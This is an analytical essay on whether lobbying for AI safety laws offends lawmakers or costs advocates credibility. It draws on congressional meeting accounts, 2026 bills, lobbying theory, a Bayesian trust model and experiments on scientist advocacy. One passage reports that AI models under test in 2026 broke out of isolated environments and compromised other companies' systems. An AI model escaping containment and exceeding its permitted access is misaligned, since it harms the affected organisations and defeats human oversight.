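# Does pushing for AI safety laws offend politicians and cost advocates their credibility?

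## What the worry is and what would count as evidence

AI safety advocates try to persuade lawmakers or the public to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. Advocacy is separate from research into that risk, though some people do both. In the United States, advocates have asked Congress and state legislatures to pass laws binding the companies that build "frontier" AI, the most powerful systems of the day. Many of them worry about extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. They are particularly concerned about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

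Some people who want AI safety laws fear that asking for them does harm. They worry that legislators will find the request annoying or outlandish, stop taking the advocates seriously, and pass less than they would have if the advocates had kept quiet.

Requests for AI safety laws are usually undramatic. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote a bill and talked to people about it. In the discussion beneath *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay on AI governance, a member of the group explains that the main plan was to have the text ready for a crisis. The group also urged people to pass the bill immediately, though it was not very optimistic that they would.

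*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, gives a detailed account of similar visits. Orpheus, who then worked on policy at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional aides in May and June 2023. Before the meetings, Orpheus consulted ten to twenty people in AI governance. Most thought the work was important but confusing, several said to go ahead, and one fairly prominent person explicitly advised against it.

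### Six harms under one name

A person who gives that advice could have any of several harms in mind, and each would leave a different trace.

- Offence: a lawmaker or aide thinks worse of an advocate because of the advocate's manner or demand. This is a private opinion, so one would look for it in anonymous surveys of aides, or in what they tell each other.
- Lost credibility: a listener becomes less ready to believe the advocate's factual claims, for instance about what an AI system did in a test. An experimenter can measure this by giving two groups the same claim, once from a speaker who also asks for a law and once from a speaker who doesn't.
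- Lost access: the advocate can no longer get a meeting, or can't get another one. Unanswered emails and refused second meetings are easy to count, at least for the advocate.
- Partisan association: people come to see the issue as belonging to one party, so the other party resists it. Polls would show the two parties' voters moving apart, and bills would lose their sponsors from one side.
- Counter-mobilisation: opponents organise in response to a campaign. One would see new lobbying, new election money or new bills to forbid the regulation in question, along with some sign (a memo, a fundraising letter) that the campaign prompted them.
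- Damage to other advocates: a careful group loses meetings or support because an office lumps it together with a wilder one. Scholars of social movements call the wider phenomenon the radical flank effect, the change, for better or worse, that a movement's more extreme members cause in support for its moderates.

Advocates can also damage one another without offending lawmakers. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) argued that AI governance was being held back by a feud between "doomers", who fear catastrophe, and "ethicists", who care more about the harms AI already does.

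Credibility is perhaps the hardest item on the list to assess, because advocates can lose it for reasons unrelated to asking for too much. Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier AI. Critics called his stake in an AI company a conflict of interest, and he gave away about $20 million of equity, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*. Asking for too little can also damage credibility. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill made the company's safety-first pitch "ring hollow". That is one journalist's view, and it concerns Anthropic's standing with safety advocates more than with Congress.

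These harms can also occur separately. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee supported it unanimously, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that four months after the letter, Fiefia won 69.5 percent of the vote in a primary against a sitting state senator. So he offended powerful people in his own party and lost the bill, but still won the nomination for a higher office. The case is weak evidence, because he is a lawmaker rather than an outside campaigner and his voters may have had little interest in AI.

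Advocates are also received well, probably more often than they cause offense. Orpheus found aides open-minded and grateful for basic explanations, and some were sincerely worried about extinction. Many were glad that somebody else was thinking about the problem but had no plan to do anything themselves. Across all those meetings, Orpheus counted roughly four aides who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help move legislation.

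### Who in an office hears the request

Members of Congress have little time for any one subject, and their staffers do most of the listening. Orpheus and hath list the usual ranks from most to least influential: chief of staff, legislative director, legislative assistant, legislative correspondent, and interns and fellows. Orpheus mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, along with a few legislative directors, and got introductions to two members. Offices differ, though, and an intern whom the boss trusts on a technical subject may have more influence than their rank suggests.

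The people advocates meet in legislative offices have roughly a hundred priorities each. Many asked Orpheus for draft legislation to accompany the licensing scheme under discussion, and Orpheus concluded that a short text written like a bill makes people take a visitor more seriously. About a tenth of the offices were considering introducing a bill or playing a core part in someone else's. The aide whom an advocate impresses or irritates usually can't decide anything, but can pass the request up or let it drop. From outside, an irritated aide looks the same as a busy one. Even a persuaded office is one among hundreds, and a bill can still fail in committee or in either chamber, or the president can veto it.

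A briefing of this kind depends heavily on whether the aide trusts the visitor, while letters, protests and campaign money depend on it less. A constituent's letter shows the office that a voter cares, and the writer needs no expertise. Its influence depends on how many others feel the same and whether the letters are genuine or the work of astroturfing (presenting a campaign organised or paid for by a few as spontaneous public feeling). A protest works through the press and the public, so it can make an issue harder to ignore even while annoying the lawmakers it targets. Money goes to election campaigns, which US law keeps separate from the official office. A donor may give a candidate a limited sum, whereas a super PAC, a type of political committee, may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. A lawmaker may detest a super PAC and still fear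 it. Causing offence therefore matters most in briefings, and evidence about manners there does not apply to letters, protests or campaign money.

### What advocates ask for

Politicians will presumably react differently to a request for a published safety plan than to a request to outlaw a technology, and the laws and bills of 2026 range from one to the other.

Disclosure duties are at the mild end and mostly involve paperwork. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft with similar duties. A developer would publish a report with each new frontier model covering its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, and would review its safety framework at least once a year.

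Strong AI legislation goes further. The term covers laws that bind the developers of the most powerful AI systems, from compulsory audits to a ban on some development. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would create a Commerce Department official to receive incident reports and license private auditors. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists the reportable incidents, which include loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

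*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised version of that bill with two newer ones. All three would let the government block dangerous models.

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which amounts to a licence.
- The SAFE AI Act, the only one with formal backing from both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let a federal agency limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

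Other proposals would license the company as well as the product. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's framework, which is not yet a bill, would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, though he rejects a full pause (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

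The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 is at the far end of the range of proposals. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and allow prison terms of up to 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that companies could face forced dissolution, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". Some campaigners want to halt all frontier development. One group, Irreplaceable, launched a seven-figure campaign for this in December 2026, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

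If we found that aides react badly to a proposed ban, we would still know little about how they react to a request for audits. How extreme a proposal seems also changes over time. Licensing was a junior visitor's talking point in 2023, and in late 2026 it was in a senator's bill.

### The comparison that a claim of backlash needs

Backlash occurs when advocacy leads to a result further from what the advocate wanted than no advocacy would have. Identifying it means comparing the same period with and without the campaign, but only one of those ever happens. Comparing the periods before and after the campaign is not a substitute, because other things change in between.

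Suppose a bill has a 10 percent chance of passing without a campaign and a 15 percent chance with one. The bill will probably fail, and observers will say the campaign failed, even though it raised the chance of passing by half. If the campaign instead lowers the chance to 5 percent, the bill will also probably fail, so we can't tell from one defeat whether the campaign helped or backfired. A campaign that has no effect has wasted its money, and perhaps a chance to do something better, but it hasn't backfired.

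The death of Utah's HB 286 therefore counts as evidence of backlash only if one can show that Utah would otherwise have passed something closer to what the bill's supporters wanted, or that the fight hardened the White House against state AI laws in general. Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft could backfire by asking for too little, because a weak bill could forestall stronger regulation later. That claim also depends on guessing what Congress would have done without the draft.

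Whether a campaign backfired also depends on its net effect. It may provoke opponents to organise and still gain more than it loses, or offend one aide while three others take up the bill. The answer can change with the period studied, since a defeated bill may leave behind legislative text and allies for a later attempt.

Researchers have some ways to estimate what would have happened without the advocacy. In a field experiment, they randomly assign people to different treatments in their ordinary setting, for example by sending legislative offices different versions of an email and counting the replies. This gives a clean comparison for small outcomes such as access. Researchers can't randomly assign a national campaign, so to study its effect on the fate of a law, they have to fall back on comparisons with similar legislatures that saw no campaign, or on records of who changed position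 and when.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Offended lawmakers seldom say so. Orpheus thought the meetings went reasonably well but pointed out that staffers are "supposed to be kind to people" and won't tell a visitor that the visit lowered their opinion of AI safety. The White House's letter to Utah is a rare case of open hostility, but it objected to a bill, not to anyone's conduct.

Advocates report their own successes, but they have donors and colleagues to satisfy, and they leave out the offices that never answered an email. Orpheus's account is better than most because it includes details that someone else could in principle check, such as introductions to colleagues and drafts that offices shared. Lawmakers sometimes give credit themselves, which is stronger evidence than an advocate's own word. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER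 Act*, Rep. Scott Peters thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for improving the bill. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes another House bill as a direct response to a July 2026 statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. But politicians use press releases partly to please allies, and the statement's signers include the industry's own chief executives, so the response to it shows little about how outsiders fare.

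The biggest difficulty is that events change minds at the same time as advocates do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models. In September ten House members from both parties cited such escapes when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Rep. Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, cited both "recent AI incidents" and expert warnings in one sentence explaining the bill's urgency, in a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both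 chambers in the November midterms, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

The run of strong bills in late 2026 can't show that advocacy worked. Without the advocacy, those bills might have come later, or they might have come sooner and with more Republican support. The bills do put some limit on how much harm advocacy could have done, because any offence advocates had given since 2023 did not stop members of Congress, including at least one Republican, from proposing to let the government block the release of an AI model.

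## The arguments for and against expecting harm

Jason Green-Lowe, then the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, argued in 2025 that lobbying for AI safety laws won't offend politicians as long as the lobbyists are minimally competent. He made this argument in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, where he urged people who fund AI safety work to move money from research to lobbying.

Green-Lowe had a stake in the answer. In a fundraising appeal from the same series of essays, he wrote that his group would have to shut down unless it found more money within 30 days, and it did eventually shut down. He also knew the work firsthand, so his stake is a reason to check his premises rather than dismiss them. He warned in the appeal that closing would damage the group's relationships with Congress and make things harder for future advocates. If that's true, advocates can leave their successors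 worse off without offending anybody, by building contacts and then disappearing.

### Green-Lowe's premises

Green-Lowe grants that a sufficiently clueless or offensive advocate can do more harm than good. His examples are telling congressional staffers that only an idiot would support further AI development, and repeatedly interrupting them and raising one's voice. He thinks advocates can easily avoid this by staying calm, asking questions, listening to the answers, offering help and being reasonably polite. Politicians deal with all sorts of people for a living, including some who are undiplomatic or unkind.

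Green-Lowe is probably right that politicians can put up with a lot, but his premise only covers offence, not credibility. Lawmakers who have learned to sit through difficult meetings have presumably also learned to smile at difficult visitors while disregarding them. Such visitors lose credibility even though they keep their access.

Some informal evidence comes from *tlevin's shortform*, a discussion thread started by the grant-maker Trevor Levin. A user called Akash reported asking roughly 20 to 40 policymakers outside AI safety circles what annoys them about meetings or wastes their time. None complained about ideas being too radical. The nearest complaint was about groups that don't understand why something can't happen, for instance because it needs a particular committee's approval, and then get upset at the delay. Akash concluded that advocates do damage by being rude or uninformed,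 explaining badly, wasting time or having nothing concrete to ask for.

This supports Green-Lowe on strong demands but not on competence, because a polite visitor can still be uninformed and waste everyone's time. It's also weak evidence, because Akash was openly sympathetic to strong AI rules, and a tactful official might not tell a sympathizer that such ideas are too radical.

Green-Lowe takes the danger of partisan association more seriously. An advocate from a place like Berkeley, where he says 90 percent voted for Kamala Harris, may not notice how their vocabulary sounds to a Republican. He thinks roughly four hours of training per person fixes this, mostly by getting people to stop making comparisons at work between AI and global warming or COVID. He also advises groups to insist on co-sponsors from both parties, hire staff from both, and check open letters for insults to either side.

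The four-hour figure comes from his own experience, and he reports no test of it. More importantly, training helps only if the advocates' language is making the issue partisan. In the comments on the essay, a reader objected that the damage had a different cause. Advocates had taken technocratic proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power, the administration adopted some of them, and many Republicans then opposed what Biden had done. Green-Lowe doubted that the opposition would last, but he agreed that pushing for an executive order without any Republican support had been careless. So an issue can become partisan because of who takes it up, and advocates have much less control over that than over their own analogies.

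Green-Lowe also argues that waiting doesn't avoid opposition, because a bill only makes existing opposition visible. By his count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed a total of 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. A bill spends months in committees and hearings, and a public relations firm can put together a campaign in a couple of weeks, so the industry would have time to fight any serious AI bill. He is replying to Anton Leicht, a policy writer who fears that defeated bills make later ones harder to pass.

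One reader objected that lobbyists don't belong to one side, since several at a single firm had represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm in 2024. Green-Lowe answered that he was counting the people watching the process, not measuring their strength. That's a fair answer, but it only shows that companies will notice a bill, not that they will fight every bill equally hard or stop organising once they have won. A company with 65 lobbyists chooses how many of them to put on AI, and presumably puts on more when it feels threatened. Advocates may therefore have some control over how much opposition they face, even if they can't control when it starts.

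His last premise is that silence also has drawbacks. If people warn about catastrophe for years and never propose a law, listeners will wonder whether they mean it, or whether the warnings are meant to distract from present-day harms. If experts keep quiet instead, the public will later ask why they didn't share what they knew. This seems right, but few people who worry about backlash recommend total silence. They mostly recommend smaller requests and more careful arguments, so the premise doesn't help advocates choose between proposing an audit bill and proposing a ban.

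Green-Lowe also argues more generally that if a donor adds 30 percent to a campaign's budget before anyone knows the result, the only reasonable prediction is that the campaign's chances go up. The essay compares this to elections, where nobody expects a candidate to lose because supporters gave too much. That's a sensible default for a competently run campaign, but sceptics claim that some campaigns are counterproductive, and giving those more money would make things worse.

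### Poisoning the well

Levin, who has helped the funder Open Philanthropy decide on AI governance grants, makes an opposing case that applies even to polite advocates. Advocates often talk about the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can take seriously at a given time, and hope to widen it by asking for something outside it. Levin thinks the metaphor misleads them, because people trying to open a window don't accidentally close it, but radical proposals can narrow the range of ideas that politicians take seriously. They do this by "poisoning the well", i.e. making the proposer, their allies and their milder ideas look unreasonable.

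He thinks policymakers don't have time to study most proposals, so they rely on quick signs of credibility and consensus, and one wild-sounding idea can become the thing they remember about a whole group of people. He prefers a "ratchet", a series of small wins that are good in themselves, hard to reverse, and make the next request smaller. His example is the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order on AI, which gave a government office the authority to collect information about frontier models. He expected that expanding such an office would be easier than creating one. Donald Trump later repealed the order, so this win did not last.

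Levin said he knew of little systematic evidence on either side. In a reply, a self-described longtime Washington person claimed that Congress now favours big requests, because the few bills it passes are either transformative or huge must-pass packages. This is only a partial objection, since the same person noted that small proposals get added to the packages.

Levin agreed with Akash that being radical and being uninformed are different faults, but thought that advocates have to explain a more radical request better. Such a request also tends to be more complicated procedurally. Amending an existing export control law is a modest task, whereas setting up an agency to license training runs involves many committees and budgets, which gives the advocate many more chances to look naive. If so, policymakers could truthfully say that radical ideas don't annoy them and still think less of the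 people who bring them.

They also disagreed about a well-known 2023 TIME article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, called for a worldwide halt, enforced if necessary by air strikes on rogue data centres. Akash thought the article had helped. Levin kept hearing "bombing datacenters" as the standard example of an extreme idea. Sometimes the example seemed to make a milder proposal look reasonable, and sometimes people used it as proof that the "doomers" were crazy or didn't understand politics. Both effects can occur at once, and we can't tell from anecdotes which is larger.

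The fear of weak arguments is separate from the fear of radical ones. In comments under his 2023 post *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act*, Levin said he was very nervous about winning short-term victories with bad arguments. He noted that even Congress had voiced doubts about the rigour of AI safety claims. He wasn't against loud groups as such, and thought an open letter calling for a pause had given policymakers in Brussels context that made a quieter group's meetings more productive.

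Mikhail Samin gives an example of a weak argument in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*. One campaign group claimed on a web page that bad actors would more likely than not use AI to hack nearly everything, shut down the internet and cause societal collapse. Samin thought a cybersecurity expert would have dismissed this, partly because defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws first. He told the group, and it changed the page. If it had not, a lawmaker who asked an expert about the page might reasonably have doubted everything else the group said, including its true claims.

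I think this is the best argument for expecting harm. It doesn't assume that lawmakers are easily offended, and it explains why an advocate may not notice the harm. A bad argument can win a meeting or even a vote, while the harm comes later and falls partly on other groups.

### Alerting politicians to AI's power

Politicians might also believe a warning and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Some governments will decide to restrain AI because it's dangerous, while others will decide to get it first because it's powerful. Early warnings about superintelligence had a similarly mixed effect. They helped create the field of AI safety, but they also convinced a few people that they should be the ones to build superintelligence. A repeat with governments could be worse, because they have more power than start-up founders.

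Samin expects the problem to be worst among intelligence agencies, which he thinks will hear points about capability ten times louder than points about danger. If an advocate asks for controls on computer chips so that criminals can't get a model that can hack everything, an official may conclude that their own country needs to get such a model first.

J.D. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, when an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and end up on top. Nate Soares quotes this answer in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. Some friends of Soares, who is MIRI's president, took it as a sign that Vance was set on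 racing, but Soares was encouraged that Vance had engaged with the question.

The remark shows that a politician can understand a warning and still reason about it in terms of rivalry, but not that the warning made him do so. Soares also quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that regulation would set America behind China in AI, and Cruz was objecting to regulation in general, not responding to a claim about extinction. American politicians had plenty of reasons to worry about Chinese AI apart from safety advocates' warnings.

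Green-Lowe thinks AI's power is no longer a secret, given that Oprah, the Pope and Joe Rogan have all talked about AI. One might reply that attention could still increase, but that reply is weaker now than it was in 2023, because members of both parties have proposed letting the government block dangerous models. Congress already knows that AI is powerful, so the remaining worry is mostly about emphasis. That justifies not dwelling on AI's offensive uses with defence officials, but it is a poor reason to avoid asking legislators for audits.

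### Hiding the concern, or apologising for it

Samin's main argument is that advocates damage their credibility by hiding why they want AI rules. Many advocates care mostly about human extinction, but talk to policymakers about biological weapons or "jailbreaks" (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) because those sound more respectable. If the resulting law requires companies to prevent jailbreaks and keep dangerous biology out of their training data, the companies will spend money to comply and carry on building more capable systems. The advocates will then have to return and explain that the law doesn't address the danger they had in mind.

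Advocates who worry about extinction but win a law to fix jailbreaks face several difficulties if they later try to change it. Policymakers have to agree to reopen a finished law, accept that there is another, larger danger, and want to help people who turn out to have been worried about extinction all along. Everybody who supported the law for its stated purpose also has to agree to the change, and some of them may have been looking forward to the economic benefits of AI once the jailbreaks were fixed. Samin thinks it's far easier to explain the actual problem at the start.

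The argument's weak point is that hiding a concern is very different from mentioning it second. Samin himself moved toward this view after talking to policy people, writing that it might be fine to use other risks to get a meeting and then raise extinction as well. He has since added that the post doesn't fully represent his views. The same conversations made him more worried about amateur outreach. People in Washington told him that specific mishaps he had feared had occurred, though he gives no details that anyone could check.

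Another objection is that most people come to care about AI through everyday concerns. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who says that people worried about present economic harms may also "believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. If politicians follow their constituents, and constituents start from jobs and fairness, those issues could lead politicians to consider extinction risk instead of distracting them from it. This is compatible with Samin's point about honesty, because an advocate can campaign on jobs and say openly that they also fear extinction.

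Soares similarly argues that an apologetic manner, rather than the claim that AI could kill everyone, puts listeners off. In his view, listeners pick up on social cues, so if a speaker acts as though the belief were shameful, they will treat it as shameful too. They are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat, which Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have also acknowledged.

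Soares's best-known anecdote is about a dinner with an elected official. Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official answered that his own worries were much bigger. He feared that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and that the process could start in as little as three years. The story is evidence about what to say rather than how to say it, because the guests chose a smaller danger than the one the official already had in mind. Soares says in a footnote that by cowardice he means content and not tone, and that advocates who seem arrogant or overconfident can cause backlash. So the claim about an apologetic manner rests mainly on his experience of such conversations.

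He applies the argument to SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it was slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares concluded that the message hadn't got through, because national politicians were discussing AI rules as ordinary red tape for a young industry. He thinks people could sense something "fishy" in a group that feared the end of the world and asked for annual reports. He admits that the evidence fit both views. The friend's view seems more plausible to me on the narrow question of passing the bill, since it's hard to name anyone who opposed SB 1047 because it was too weak. Soares's view is stronger on whether politicians learned anything about the risk from the bill.

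Soares also describes seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some praised the book privately, but no member of Congress who did so had been willing to endorse it publicly. People chose whether to reply, so the responses are weak evidence of how the average listener would react. But they do suggest that a politician may take no offense at a blunt claim and still see a risk in repeating it.

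*The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) argues that advocates who worry about respectability misunderstand the problem. Gabriel Alfour, who devised a plan for the campaign group ControlAI to brief institutions directly on extinction risk, says most policymakers have never heard the case, whereas advocacy organisations behave as if policymakers had heard it and needed persuading. If so, the main harm from caution is that lawmakers stay ignorant. But it also means that a lawmaker's whole impression of the subject comes from the first advocate they meet, so it is important that the first meeting goes well.

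### Three ideas from political science

Three ideas about lobbying from political science lead to fairly different predictions about where harm would come from.

One argument is that lobbyists depend on their credibility. A lawmaker can't check most of what lobbyists say, but will meet many of them again. A lobbyist caught in a falsehood loses influence in every later meeting with that lawmaker, so even a self-interested lobbyist has a reason to be accurate. If the same holds for AI safety, false claims will reduce advocates' influence, but strong demands in themselves won't necessarily do so. The incentive to be accurate is weaker for a group that expects few later meetings, either because it is about to run out of money or because it believes only a few years remain in which a law could matter. Levin makes a related point when he says that trying for a 2 percent chance at the ideal policy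 makes sense if there is no time to build on small wins. He thinks even five years is enough time to do better by building on them.

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help lawmakers who already agree with them, instead of buying votes or changing minds. A lawmaker wants to make progress on several issues but is short of time, staff and information. When a lobbyist supplies research, draft text and political intelligence on one issue, work on that issue takes the lawmaker less time and effort, so the lawmaker does more of it.

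If this is right, advocates lose little by offending a hostile office, which wasn't going to help anyway, but a lot by wasting a friendly office's time. The theory fits with the aides who asked Orpheus for draft legislation, and with Samin's advice to bring a proposed bill. It also suggests judging success by how much laborious work an office does to help, rather than by how pleasant the meeting was. Samin recommended this measure after his talks with policy people, and wrote that even introductions aren't a reliable sign of interest. The theory is less encouraging about the benefits of advocacy, because advocates can only subsidise the work of allies they already have.

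David Austen-Smith and John Wright argued in *Counteractive Lobbying* (1994) that a group lobbies a lawmaker who already agrees with it when opponents are lobbying the same lawmaker and might change the lawmaker's mind. They tested this on Robert Bork's failed nomination to the Supreme Court in 1987 and found that groups did lobby friendly lawmakers to counter the other side.

This theory partly supports Green-Lowe's claim about opposition, since it predicts that companies will respond once advocates start to make headway with industry-friendly lawmakers, whenever that happens. But it contradicts his suggestion that the total amount of opposition is fixed, because in this theory lobbying by one side prompts lobbying by the other. The response is mainly defensive, so on its own it would shrink advocates' gains rather than leave things worse than before. A backlash would require something more,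 such as opponents building a permanent organisation and then using it to seek laws that forbid regulation.

### What a false claim costs, and what a strong demand costs

A small calculation helps to separate an advocate's mistakes from their ambitions. Suppose a lawmaker meets a new group and thinks it is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful group's factual claims are right 90 percent of the time, and a careless group's 50 percent. The lawmaker then learns whether one of the group's claims was true.

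Bayes' rule tells the lawmaker how to update. Take the odds that the group is careful, and multiply them by how much more likely a careful group was to produce the observed result. A true claim is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely from a careful group, and a false one is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. Starting from odds of 1 to 1, we get:

| What the lawmaker has found | Odds that the group is careful | Probability |
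|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 50% |
| One true claim | 1.8 | 64% |
| One false claim | 0.2 | 17% |
| One false, one true | 0.36 | 26% |
| One false, two true | 0.65 | 39% |
| One false, three true | 1.17 | 54% |

One false claim cuts trust in a group from 50 to about 17 percent, while one true claim raises it only to about 64. A group needs three true claims to undo a false one. False claims change trust more because careful groups seldom make them, whereas even careless groups are right half the time.

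Unlike a factual claim, a demand such as "ban superintelligence" can't turn out to be false. It should lower the lawmaker's trust only if careless groups make such demands more often than careful ones do. If 20 percent of careful groups and 40 percent of careless groups ask for a ban, the odds that the group is careful halve, and trust falls to 33 percent. One true claim then brings it back to 47 percent. With these numbers, a strong demand lowers trust much less than a falsehood does.

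Levin and Soares can then be read as disagreeing about who makes which demands. Levin thinks policymakers associate radical requests with careless people, while Soares thinks a tiny request looks odd coming from somebody who predicts extinction. Either could be right about a given lawmaker. The association Levin describes can also change, because asking for a ban stops being a sign of carelessness if respected scientists start doing it.

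Predictions of extinction fit the model less well because nobody can check them for years, but a lawmaker can still judge them by how plausible they sound. Suppose every group has to say whether some danger is real, with the same accuracy as before, and the lawmaker thinks there's a 10 percent chance that it is. A careful group would then say the danger is real 18 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), and a careless one 50 percent of the time. Hearing a group say so cuts the lawmaker's trust in it from 50 to about 26 percent, before anyone has checked the claim. If the lawmaker already thinks the danger is 50 percent likely, the warning has no effect on trust. At 80 percent, it raises trust to about 60 percent. The same honest warning can therefore hurt an advocate's credibility with one lawmaker and help it with another, and the harm should shrink as events make the warning more believable.

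All these numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. It treats claims as equally important and independent of each other, whereas lawmakers probably care more about an error in a headline claim than one in a footnote. In the model, a neutral party checks claims, but in practice an opponent may announce that a claim is false. A careless group could also build trust by choosing to make safe, boring statements. Lawmakers may judge all AI safety groups together, in which case one group's false claim damages the others' credibility too. A lawmaker who fully trusts an advocate may still vote no because of party leaders, donors or voters at home.

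## Experiments on public trust in scientists who advocate

Researchers can measure how much a demand reduces trust in the person making it, at least when that person is a scientist addressing the public. They usually invent a scientist, randomly assign people to read different versions of what the scientist said or did, and ask how credible the scientist seems.

### Six posts by a fictional scientist

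John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the most commonly cited experiment of this kind in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,235 American adults online. Everyone read a short biography of a fictional Dr. Dave Wilson, who was a climate scientist in one version and the chief meteorologist of a local television station in another. Each person then read one Facebook post in which Wilson promoted an interview he had given. Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, lists what the six possible posts contained:

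1. a recent finding, that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million
2. the risks and impacts of climate change
3. the pros and cons of two policies for limiting climate change
4. a call for action, without specifying which action
5. a call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants that burn coal
6. a call to build more nuclear power plants

Readers then rated Wilson on nine qualities, three each for competence (expert, competent, intelligent), integrity (trustworthy, honest, sincere) and goodwill (sensitive, concerned about society, caring about society). His credibility score was the average of the nine ratings. Readers also said how much they trusted climate scientists or weathercasters in general.

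Only the nuclear post lowered Wilson's credibility, and Eos reported that it did so only slightly. The publisher's summary, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), reports that five of the six statements were harmless. But the post about the 400 parts per million contained no advocacy and served as the baseline, so only the other four are evidence that advocacy did no harm. General trust in climate scientists didn't noticeably fall either.

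Kotcher and colleagues weren't sure why nuclear power was different. Just over half of Americans in a 2014 poll opposed building more nuclear plants, so readers may have disliked the policy itself. They may also have suspected that Wilson was using climate change as an excuse to expand nuclear power. Either explanation would mean that readers objected to the specific policy rather than to a scientist advocating one.

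The lack of detectable harm is good evidence against a large loss of credibility, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one. About 200 people read each of the six posts, and a comparison between two groups of that size has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a drop of 0.15 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's ratings normally differ from each other. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.)

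Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the results in a commentary published with the study. He also warned scientists not to take them as a "green light" to say or do anything without thinking about the consequences for themselves, other scientists and their audience. The study's design gives some reasons for his caution. One of Kotcher's co-authors explained in The Conversation that readers saw a post about an interview, not the interview itself, and rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Wilson was also an older white man, and advocacy may hurt his credibility less than it would hurt other scientists'. Conservatives found him less credible whether he advocated or not, so keeping quiet about policy wouldn't have made them trust him more.

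### Asking for laws, and going to rallies

AI safety advocates mostly ask for laws, which is stronger advocacy than a Facebook post. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, had 2,453 American adults read newspaper opinion pieces by a fictional Dr. Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In some pieces Wilson only described the danger. In others Wilson also asked for a law, either to warn the public or to regulate or compel. On flu, for instance, Wilson asked for either hand-washing signs in restaurants and public buildings or compulsory annual flu shots.

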